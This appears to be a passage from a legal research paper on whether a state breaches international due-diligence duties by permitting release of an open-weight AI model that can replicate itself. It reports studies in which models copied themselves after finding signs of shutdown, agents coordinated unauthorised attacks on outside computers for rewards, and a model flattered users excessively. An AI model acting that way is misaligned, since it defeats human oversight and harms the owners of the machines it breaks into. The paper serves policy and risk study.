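Models have tried to replicate when researchers put them under pressure. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a server cluster and faced operational difficulties. Pan and colleagues saw an agent working on an unrelated task copy itself after it found signs that people meant to shut it down. These situations were staged, and it's hard to know how often similar ones arise in ordinary use.

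A later incident suggests that models' inclination to replicate is less settled than UK AISI's finding implied. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI used a message board inside the company's systems to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside computers, including Hugging Face's, in pursuit of rewards. The agents did not copy themselves elsewhere, but they took harmful steps that nobody had asked for, and breaking into other people's machines is also a step in replication.

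State E hardly needs to prove that the model is inclined to replicate in order to show notice of the risk, since a criminal can instruct it to. Such proof would help State E mainly under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which best fit cases where a model spreads without anyone directing it.

### When copies multiply

A model that can copy itself may still fail to spread. Suppose each copy makes *n* attempts to install another before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. Each copy then leaves *n* × *s* successors on average, so the number of copies grows from one generation to the next only if *n* × *s* is greater than 1.

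The number of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one successor on average. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of one success in three, that takes four attempts per copy. At the rate of 2 in 32, or about 6%, it takes seventeen. The lower rate is probably the better guide, because it counts only copies that went on to launch an attack of their own, while the higher one counts any copy that answered a request. But it rests on only two successes, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%, which puts the number of attempts needed anywhere from 5 to nearly 60.

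Claude Opus 4.6's 81% rate would be the wrong number to use, because the copy it left behind was a Qwen model, and any further replication would happen at that model's lower rate.

These averages also leave out the role of chance. If every copy makes four independent attempts to replicate, each with a one-in-three chance of success, an outbreak that starts from a single copy still dies out about 43% of the time, because all the early attempts may fail. An outbreak that starts from ten copies almost never dies out. Someone who deliberately spreads M can therefore make this kind of early failure much less likely by launching it several times.

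Crawley and Tanaka put the same condition as an equation for how a population of agents, *N*, changes over time:

τ · d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

Here τ is how long an attempt takes, *q* is the chance that it succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the share of agents lost during τ. The population grows when κ*q* exceeds μ. If one in ten agents is lost during τ, each lasts for about ten attempts, so when each success adds one agent, the condition is the same as *n* × *s* > 1.

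The calculation changes if agents cooperate. Crawley and Tanaka replace *q* with a success rate that rises with the size of the group, because agents can divide up the work and share what they find. There may then be a critical population below which the group shrinks and above which it grows, even though the model is the same. Suppose again that one agent in ten disappears per attempt and each success adds an average of one agent per member. A small group that succeeds 5% of the time dies out, while a large one that succeeds 15% of the time keeps growing. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that this simple theory predicts real outbreaks, but it is a reason to doubt that testing one agent, or a handful, would reveal what thousands could do.

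Nobody knows the real values of *n* and *s*. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the chance of finding a suitable machine was 100% by design. If an agent on the open internet found a machine as weak as the laboratory ones only once in fifty attempts, a 33% success rate would fall to about 0.7%, and growth would require more than 150 attempts. At up to an hour each, those could take a little over six days, less than the ten-day median for detecting an intrusion. If suitable machines are a hundred times rarer still, or if the transfers expose the copies within hours, the outbreak dies out. The calculation shows which facts matter, but State E can't use it to prove that M was bound to spread, nor can State A use it to rule out spread.

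### What State A should have known

Under the test in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, it is enough that State A should normally have learned of a serious risk of an outbreak, even if it didn't know the odds. But *Corfu Channel* does not let a court presume that knowledge from State A's control of its territory alone, so State E would need evidence about M, or models like it, that State A had or could have obtained before the release.

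If a public institute in State A tested M, the results plainly count as the government's own knowledge. A state with no institute gains little advantage from having no results, because under the 2025 climate opinion a state is expected to look for such information.

The opinion takes cost into account, but at least the basic test for replication is cheap. Air and colleagues published their test environment, and at the prices they give for a small model, fifty one-hour runs on two rented machines would cost at most about $200, not counting staff. Testing larger models costs more, but a wealthy state that hosts large AI developers could hardly argue that it can't afford it. A poor state might be able to argue this, although it could still read what other governments publish.

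The assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the closest real example of such a warning. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The evaluators gave the model access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

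The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators cautioned that the test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a separate test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of what the target runs, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved in about half the tasks. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed.

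The assessment didn't cover Kimi K3's ability to copy itself, but a careful official could have combined its results with earlier work. Air and colleagues had shown in May that much smaller open-weight models could install and restart themselves on weak machines, and the July assessment showed that Kimi K3 could sometimes get through a whole network of such machines. The natural next step was to test whether it could do both. There was time for this, because Moonshot offered the model through its servers for eleven days before the planned release of the weights, and the two institutes needed only seven days to produce their results.

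The testing governments were not the state of origin, but nothing in the duty of prevention limits a state to evidence it produced itself. If Britain publishes a warning about a model from State A four days before the model's release, State A would find it hard to say that it could not have known. It could fairly say that four days are too few to set up a licensing system, but asking the developer to wait is a much smaller step.

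If State A tested M competently and found that it could not replicate, that would be a strong defence even if M later spread, because the duty concerns the state's conduct. A court should consider how hard the testers tried, since Pan and colleagues achieved replication with models weaker than those that the large developers had cleared. It should also consider when the test was done. Success on the same task rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, so a negative result for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. A test of M in its published form also would not establish what M can do after users have removed its safeguards.

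The case where nobody tested M is harder. State A did not know whether M could replicate, but a state that avoids an easy test so that it can later deny knowledge has not taken due care. Even an honest oversight may not excuse it. Developers usually publish general benchmark scores with a new model, and Pan and colleagues found that these scores predicted fairly well whether a model could copy itself. If M scored as well as models already known to replicate, State A had a reason to test it. If M was small and weak by the standards of its day, State A would have a much better excuse.

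### Whether the experts thought it mattered

State A can also cite expert doubts about the danger. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the two relevant studies pointed in opposite directions. But the review only covers systems up to mid-2025, before the chain experiments, and its ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues also warn that loss-of-control risks can look less well supported than simpler risks that are no more serious.

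The developers' conduct is stronger evidence for State A. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its third level of safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced it to a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so replication no longer holds up a release. If two leading companies stopped treating replication as a reason to delay, a government that did the same seems less careless.

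This argument has limited force. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, where replication would normally begin with a theft, so their judgment about those models doesn't carry over to one whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic later warned about small models that can spread on household devices, so it evidently did not regard the subject as closed. And if developers no longer have to test for replication before a release, a government can't assume that they have done so, which gives State A a reason to do its own testing or to require it.

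### Grades of ability

Courts have not yet decided how much a model must do in a test before a state has notice. The experiments suggest five grades, and each should prompt a different response.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Example | What a careful state should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model can do separate steps | UK AISI's component tests | Have someone test the whole sequence |
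| 2 | It can install a working copy on a machine it may already use | Pan and colleagues | Test whether it can also break in |
| 3 | It can break into a weak machine, and the copy can do the same | Air and colleagues | Assess the danger before release and set conditions |
| 4 | It can do this against ordinary defences, without being told the target | None published | Stop the release until the risk is under control |
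| 5 | Its copies multiply under realistic conditions, or have already spread | None observed | Stop the release and warn other states |

Grade 3 is the best threshold for finding that State A had notice of a serious risk. Under the climate opinion, plausible indications of danger are enough to require attention, and a demonstration of every step from break-in to repetition is stronger evidence than that. Grade 2 would be too low because some models released in 2024 already meet it. Most capable open-weight models would then count as known dangers, and a state would learn little about any one of them. A Grade 2 result should still lead a state to ask for a further test.

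State A will argue for grade 4, on the ground that a model that can defeat only a deliberately vulnerable server threatens nobody. This argument has some force, because many laboratory hazards never leave the laboratory. But researchers may not be able to produce grade 4 evidence safely. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible research on the most dangerous abilities may never reach realistic conditions, since nobody should release a replicating model onto the internet to see how far it gets. Governments could help by building closed networks with active defenders. Until they do, a rule that requires grade 4 evidence would in practice often apply only after a model had begun to spread.

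On this view, State A had notice in the easy-test variant, where M had replicated in a laboratory on machines that testers had left vulnerable. It therefore had to find out more and consider precautions in proportion to a danger of uncertain size. It did not necessarily have to ban the release. How much it had to do depends partly on whether it could still act once the weights were public.

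## What control is lost once weights are public

A state can allow a risky activity with fewer precautions if it will be able to stop the activity later. With a closed AI model, it usually can. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI published the same year, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

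A government can use the same controls through the developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so, according to Khawam, it disabled both models for all its customers. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order was an unpublished letter and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The letter could stop all use because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. If State A sent the same letter to the developer of M a week after M's weights were published, the letter would affect only the developer's later models.

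| Means of control | Closed model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | The developer can close it at once | Users need no account |
| Monitoring | The developer can inspect requests | Only a company that hosts the model for others can do so |
| Patching | The developer changes the one version that everybody uses | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
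| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can take down its own download page |
| Government order | It reaches every user through the developer | It reaches the developer, hosting sites and known users |

Licence terms do not restore control. A developer can prohibit harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use that Meta's licence explicitly ruled out. Tracing works somewhat better. Developers can embed a signal in the weights that lets an investigator recognise modified versions of the model. Such a signal would help State E prove that the copies in its hospitals came from M, but it would not keep the copies out, and a determined user can defeat it.

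### Whether safeguards can survive publication

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering hazardous material out of the data before training as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A model trained on filtered data never acquires the hazardous knowledge, so a user cannot recover it simply by removing safeguards.

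Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to strengthen the filtering of training data. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and left out the most medical fifth of the training text. At every fiftieth training step, they also trained the model to do worse on some of the documents they had left out. To simulate an attack, they then retrained each model on medical research papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens (short pieces of text) of retraining, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The ratio was only three for the smallest model, so the method may be more effective on larger models.

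Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the largest model originally trained on. The models were also much smaller than the Qwen models that replicated in Air and colleagues' tests.

Filtering training data is a doubtful safeguard against replication. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Replication depends largely on ordinary skills, such as moving files, installing software and starting a server. Removing these skills would make a model a poor programming assistant and harder to sell. A filtered model can also use information it finds while running, and an agent with a web browser can look up most installation instructions.

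By late 2026, research had made some kinds of knowledge harder to restore in small models, but it had not produced a safeguard State A could rely on, so State A cannot count M's refusals among its precautions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to assess what a well-resourced user could get the model to do after retraining it, and to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, so it is hard to dismiss as the view of opponents of open release.

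### What a state can still do

State A keeps some influence after the developer publishes M. Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining points of control. But nearly all the remaining controls work by putting pressure on people or companies, and a model that copies itself depends on fewer of them than one that only answers questions.

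A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete M's page. If M only gave advice, this would stop some unskilled criminals from getting it, although other users may already have uploaded altered versions. But a copy that spreads by itself can copy its weights directly from one machine to the next, so deleting the page would make it slightly harder to download a fresh copy but would not stop the spread.

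Cloud companies can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations, where these apply, by regulating such companies in proportion to the risk. This would work fairly well against a criminal who rents processors to run M, and against an agent that tries to rent its own, if identity checks still stop it. It would work badly when a copy breaks into a server that a hospital already rents, because the cloud company would see a known customer running an AI model.

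The cost of computing also gives less protection against models that can replicate themselves. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power. But a model that takes over other people's machines does not have to pay for them. Refusing to sell chips to a suspicious buyer does little to slow copies running on processors that somebody else has bought.

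Regulators can order companies that build M into their products to monitor it, install a corrected version or replace it. These orders could prevent much of the harm if the danger were that M gave customers harmful answers. But in an outbreak no company operates the copies, so the orders would not reach them. Companies that use M legitimately would mainly be potential victims, because their machines have the processors and software that a copy needs.

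Export controls only work if there is an exporter to regulate. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads China's proposed controls as a sign that the government could stop the flow of open models abroad, though it is not doing so now. Such controls would apply to models not yet released. For models already abroad, the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises awkward cases, such as an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or an American start-up's improved version that somebody later hosts in Europe. Lawyers can identify a company in each of these cases, but when a copy of a model in Finland installs another in India, there is no exporter to license or fine.

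Defending the likely targets is probably the most useful measure left. Better security lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, and faster detection gives each copy less time to make others. Bengio and colleagues recommend work on resilience because prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. Open models can help with defence. Hugging Face used a Chinese one to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems after hosted models had blocked the work. But a replicating model is harder to defend against than a criminal who asks M for advice, because it can attack many places at once and survive on machines that nobody maintains. In the longest chain that Air and colleagues recorded, the copies used a different weakness each time, so fixing one would not have been enough. State A also has no authority over computers in State E, so it can send a warning and technical details, but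 State E has to do the repairs.

State A might object that the contrast is exaggerated. Researchers often treat self-replication as part of the risk of loss of control, and Tse and colleagues leave that risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. They promise to add it if the evidence changes. Z.AI's commercial interest in open release is a reason for some caution about the omission. The omission also matters less than it might seem, because the framework covers deliberate misuse, including by a criminal who sets M loose.

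### Why the care has to come first

Due diligence normally continues for as long as the risky activity does. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that states must, where necessary, monitor a project's effects throughout its life. Monitoring a mill helps because the regulator can order a filter if the mill starts to pollute. Most of the measures that would work against M are no longer available once its weights are published, so a state that waits until then will have few precautions left to take. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that every step a developer takes before release matters more because release is irreversible.

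Irreversibility may also raise the standard of care. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, cites an advisory opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called for stringent care where states' conduct creates a high risk of serious and irreversible environmental harm. She also quotes two dissenting judges in *Pulp Mills* who found a preventive approach especially convincing in such cases.

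State A can fairly reply that the opinion concerned greenhouse gases and the sea, and that the harm itself must be irreversible. Nobody can recall M, but State E can clean its servers and restore its records from backups. The argument for a stricter standard is therefore much stronger if the likely victims are hospital patients than if they are banks.

State A also knows the least about M before publication, when it can do the most to control it. After publication, thousands of users test the model, and incidents may reveal abilities that no laboratory found. These discoveries do not make an earlier reasonable decision careless, but they can create new obligations. If the first sign that M replicates appears a month after publication, State A has to do what it still can, such as warning other governments and asking hosting sites to remove the model.

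### When the breach is complete

In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted a separate set of articles on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts. Under article 14(3), a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. On this view, State A breaches its duty when copies of M disable systems in State E, months after publication. It has not breached the duty on the day of publication, however careless it was. Coco and Dias place the breach later still, when State A has also failed to compensate.

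On the other view, due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes no effort has already breached it, just as a driver who speeds past a school has broken the law without hitting anyone. Sulyok defends a version of this view. She argues that the duty of prevention has a forward-looking part as well as a backward-looking one, and that a state can breach the duty by creating a foreseeable risk of significant harm. She accepts that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part without material harm.

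The Commission saw no conflict between an obligation of conduct and article 14(3). Its commentary describes most duties of prevention as duties to make best efforts, but still dates the breach from the event. The event rule is also practical, because without it every state that allowed an inadequately tested model would be in breach at once, including for the many models that never hurt anybody.

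A 2015 judgment suggests a way to combine the two views. Costa Rica had built a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the effects on its neighbour. The International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's claim of significant harm because Nicaragua had not proved it. But the Court held that Costa Rica had breached a separate duty under general international law to assess projects that risk significant harm across a border, and that breach did not depend on damage. The only remedy the Court gave Nicaragua for it was a declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully.

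In the standard case, State E has a narrow claim before any outbreak. It probably cannot establish a breach of the main duty, because it has not yet been harmed. It can argue that State A should not have allowed publication without assessing M, provided that a court extends the duty of assessment from roads and mills to software. If it succeeds, it might get a declaration, and it could press State A to test M now and share the results. No court order could make the weights private again. State E may also have to explain why it is entitled to complain, since nearly every connected country is in the same position before the first attack.

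Once the harm occurs, State E can bring a claim for the main breach, but the court has to look back months, to the period before publication, to decide whether State A took enough care. Under article 14(3), a careless state can normally still avoid a breach by acting before the harm arrives. For example, the owner of a badly designed dam can lower the water. State A has mostly lost that chance once the weights are public, although it has not yet broken the main duty. If the outbreak goes on, so does the breach. International law would ordinarily require State A to end the breach, but State A cannot switch off the copies, so State E's practical remedy is likely to be compensation.

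The choice between the two views could decide whether a court can hear the case. Suppose State A accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice after the release but before the outbreak, and only for events after its acceptance. If the breach occurs when the harm does, State E's claim falls within the Court's jurisdiction. If the breach was the lack of effort before publication, State A can argue that the breach predates its acceptance.

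### Gene drives and modified organisms

Biologists have also faced the problem of releasing something that nobody can recall. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so a genetic change can spread through a wild population from a small release, even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers have built gene drives in mosquitoes in the hope of reducing malaria. Once released, these mosquitoes could cross borders, and a country that regretted the release could not collect them.

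The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, covers living modified organisms that cross borders, and many of its controls apply before release. When an exporter first ships such an organism for release into another country's environment, the importing state must receive notice and may refuse, even without full scientific certainty about the danger. Each party must also take appropriate measures to prevent organisms from crossing borders by accident, including requiring a risk assessment before the first release. If a party learns of a release that may spread and cause significant harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected.

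These rules for accidental crossings come close to what State E would want from State A. They require an assessment while the state can still say no, and a warning afterwards because little else is possible. The rules for shipments fit much less well, because they are written for an exporter and an importing country that can refuse the shipment. M instead becomes available everywhere at once.

State A can reply that countries needed a treaty to create these duties, and that no treaty imposes them for model weights. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, is not a party to the Protocol. State E could cite the Protocol as evidence of how careful states handle the release of something that can spread on its own, but not as a rule that binds State A.

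A modified mosquito starts to breed once it is released, whereas M is an inert file until somebody runs it as an agent. This difference weakens the comparison most in the variant where a stranger has to retrain M first. Once it is running, M is in some ways more dangerous. A gene drive usually stays within one species and needs many generations to spread, while copies of M can multiply within an hour, which leaves little time for a warning to be useful. But M is easier to fight, because the owner of an infected server can wipe it and close the hole through which the copy entered, while nobody can deal with each mosquito in a forest.

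### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. Nobody does this on a large scale, and no treaty deals specifically with it, so Sulyok asks how far the customary duty of prevention limits it. She distinguishes three readings of the duty. The strictest forbids a state to deploy a technology that will cause significant harm abroad. A middle reading allows deployment if the state first meets legal conditions, such as an impact assessment and full disclosure. The weakest allows it as long as the state tries to limit the side effects. Sulyok rejects the weakest because it leaves little of the duty's preventive purpose.

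Her argument helps State E because it applies the general duty to a new technology before anyone has suffered harm and without a special treaty. The middle reading is also close to what State E needs. If State A had allowed publication only after a serious assessment, most of the complaint about its conduct would no longer apply.

But spraying is irreversible in almost the opposite way from publication. A state that sprays keeps control of the programme and can stop whenever it likes, since the particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a few years. Temperatures would then rise abruptly, however, and the state might have to keep spraying for centuries to avoid this. State A instead gives up control at the start and cannot get it back. Due diligence for spraying would involve a very long commitment to maintain the programme, and a rule designed for that problem would be of little use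 for M.

The two cases also differ in their evidence and in how governments have acted. Sulyok can point to climate scientists' confident findings about what would happen if spraying stopped, but there is no comparable agreement about replicating models. Governments have also been wary of spraying. In February 2024 African states refused to discuss a Swiss proposal on further solar geoengineering research, and later that year the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium. By contrast, governments have interfered little as developers released one capable open-weight model after another. Because custom depends on what states do, State A can fairly argue that its conduct was normal.

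The actor is different too. One of Sulyok's main arguments comes from *Bosnia v. Serbia*, where the Court remarked that a state cannot satisfy an obligation to prevent something in which it actively took part. That argument works well against a government that sends up its own aircraft. State A did not publish M but let somebody else do so, and State E has to show what follows from that.

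## What it means for a state to permit a release

A private developer published M, and international law does not ordinarily treat a company's conduct as the conduct of the state where it operates. State E therefore has to complain about something State A itself did or failed to do, such as passing a law, granting a licence or leaving a gap in its rules. Governments allow open-weight releases in several ways, and each gives State E a different complaint.

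### Acts and omissions

A state can break international law by doing nothing. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice explained that a state can breach a duty to prevent by failing to take suitable measures, whereas it becomes an accomplice only through positive action. Under the Court's 2025 climate opinion, a state is likewise responsible for failing to regulate private companies with due care, though not for the companies' emissions themselves.

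The Court also gave examples of how a state may fail to protect the climate, including granting licences to explore for fossil fuels and subsidising those fuels. These are acts, and the Court treated them as part of the same failure. State E can likewise rely on State A's acts and omissions together.

The distinction between licensing a release and failing to prevent one mainly affects proof. A licence leaves a document that may show what officials knew and when. To prove an omission, State E has to identify something State A should have done and show that State A had reason and means to do it.

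### Five positions a state can take

Suppose State A has no law on publishing model weights. The complaint then concerns only an omission, and State A has shown almost no diligence, because under the climate opinion every state is expected to have at least a working system of rules that covers private operators. State A could still have taken some care without a statute, for example by testing M or asking the developer to wait. It may also have more power than it admits. The US Commerce Department used its general powers over exports to stop foreign use of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

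A law that exempts open models puts State A in a slightly different position. Passing the exemption was an act, but the harm comes from what it left unregulated, so a court would probably still treat the complaint as a failure to regulate. The exemption also weakens two defences. State A can hardly claim that it never considered open weights or had no system for regulating them, since it had one and exempted them. Its reasons for the exemption may help, because due diligence allows a state to consider an activity's benefits, and legislators may have accepted that open models help defenders, as more than 70 companies argued in their July 2026 letter. State E would ask whether anyone also considered the danger to people abroad.

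If State A reviews M and allows the release, the authorisation is an act of the state, but the publication is still the developer's act, just as Uruguay did not become the operator of the pulp mills it authorised. Of all the positions, this one lets a state show the most diligence, if its review is serious. A review in which an official only checks that the form is complete shows little care. A review also creates evidence. If the file records that M copied itself from one test machine to another, State E can prove that State A had actual knowledge of this ability.

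A government may go further and promote open release, for instance by paying for the computing or making openness a national goal. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models. Subsidies and official programmes are acts of the state, but they don't make a developer's release an act of the state. For that, State A would have to instruct the developer, or direct or control the release. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, even extensive military and financial support did not make the killings Yugoslavia's own acts. Promoting open release is not careless in itself, since governments promote air travel and also regulate aircraft strictly. But a court can expect more of a state that promotes release, because a government that pays for a model can attach conditions to the money. A state that promotes open release without testing any models would have trouble justifying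 the lack of testing.

Finally, State A's own agency might publish M. The release would then be an act of the state, because international law attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. In September 2025, for example, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, published an open model called Apertus, though a state might dispute whether a university is one of its organs. State E would still have to prove carelessness, since publishing M is not itself an attack on a hospital. But State A could not argue that it lacked the legal power to stop the release or the access to test M first, so its diligence would depend entirely on how the agency tested M and decided to publish it.

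In the standard case, M's publication is lawful and the government does nothing, so State A either has no relevant law or has exempted open models. How careless this is depends partly on what other governments have been able to do.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or licenses. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

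- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetical operations (100 trillion trillion) to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities at the time of export.

The size condition would cover the most models at present. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. Developers could avoid the size condition by building a model slightly below the limit. The ranking condition is the vaguest. The draft names no ranking body, and the qualities it lists include safety, training efficiency and how often users call a model worldwide, so a model might need a licence because it came tenth on a single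 measure.

The draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall published weights, but ChinaTalk points out that it also gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final.

New open releases would need a licence if the model met one of the conditions, but the licence might be a formality. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, in effect as soon as the exporter files. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found the practical meaning of this promise unclear. If the final rules keep it, a licence for an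 open model would show that the ministry knew about the release, but not that anyone had assessed the danger.

The controls on closed access are lighter still. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or over the internet without a licence, because the weights would stay in China. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but an automatic licence would be available if the Chinese company ran the servers itself.

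China's motives for the controls are mixed. The ministry's text says the restrictions should keep AI under human control, and warns that malicious actors could use some of these technologies to endanger national security and the common security of humanity. The draft would ban the export of certain AI systems that write malicious code and alter it to escape detection. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls as an attempt to protect tools that Beijing considers vital to competition with Washington. Chinese officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. ChinaTalk sees the entry on large models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that give China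 leverage over other countries. Another entry bans the export of models of any size trained on what China classifies as core data, which has little to do with protecting foreigners.

By late 2026 China also had some evidence of harm abroad. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The attacks did not require the model to replicate itself, but Chinese officials could no longer regard harm from open models as foreign speculation.

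The ministry stopped taking comments on 15 November and, as far as is known, had not published a final version by early December. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, Yulchon expects the government to settle the scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the amendment a proposal on 3 December.

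Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies with the ministry beforehand. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by a Beijing law firm, counts licensing model weights for use abroad as a transfer that must be registered. The firm cautions companies not to treat the proposed benefits for open-sourcing as current law. It's less certain whether a developer has to register when it uploads weights for anyone to use. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, and found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a registration system.

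### The United States

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not on published weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to post them for the whole world. This distinction makes sense if the purpose is to keep valuable weights from rivals, since a control on something anyone can download achieves nothing, but it makes much less sense as protection for State E. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, before exporters had to comply.

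The June 2026 order against Anthropic also concerned closed models. The department revoked it within a few weeks, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen trade office. Meanwhile, American developers remained free to publish the weights of their own models. State E could argue from this contrast that the United States intervened where it already had the most control. The United States could answer that it acted against the models it thought most capable, and that no open model then matched them.

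Federal testing of open models has consisted of gathering and publishing information. When CAISI, the American testing institute, assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published its findings and left the decision about the weights to Moonshot.

Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act bill that would expand reporting of safety incidents and add audits covering recursive self-improvement, where AI does much of the work of developing its own successors and people do little of it. At the start of December the bill's sponsor was still revising it. A California law, SB 53, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold and requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. International law treats the acts of California's legislature as acts of the United States, so SB 53 is also evidence of American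 diligence.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act binds its 27 member states. It applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Open models are exempt from some duties to supply technical documentation unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model. That is a tenth of the American and Chinese figure, so the largest Chinese training runs would exceed the European threshold but not China's. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable.

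The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks it finds, and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. The Commission supervises the developer's own assessment but does not approve a release in advance. If dissatisfied, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would come too late for an open model, so preventing harm depends mostly on the duties that apply before release.

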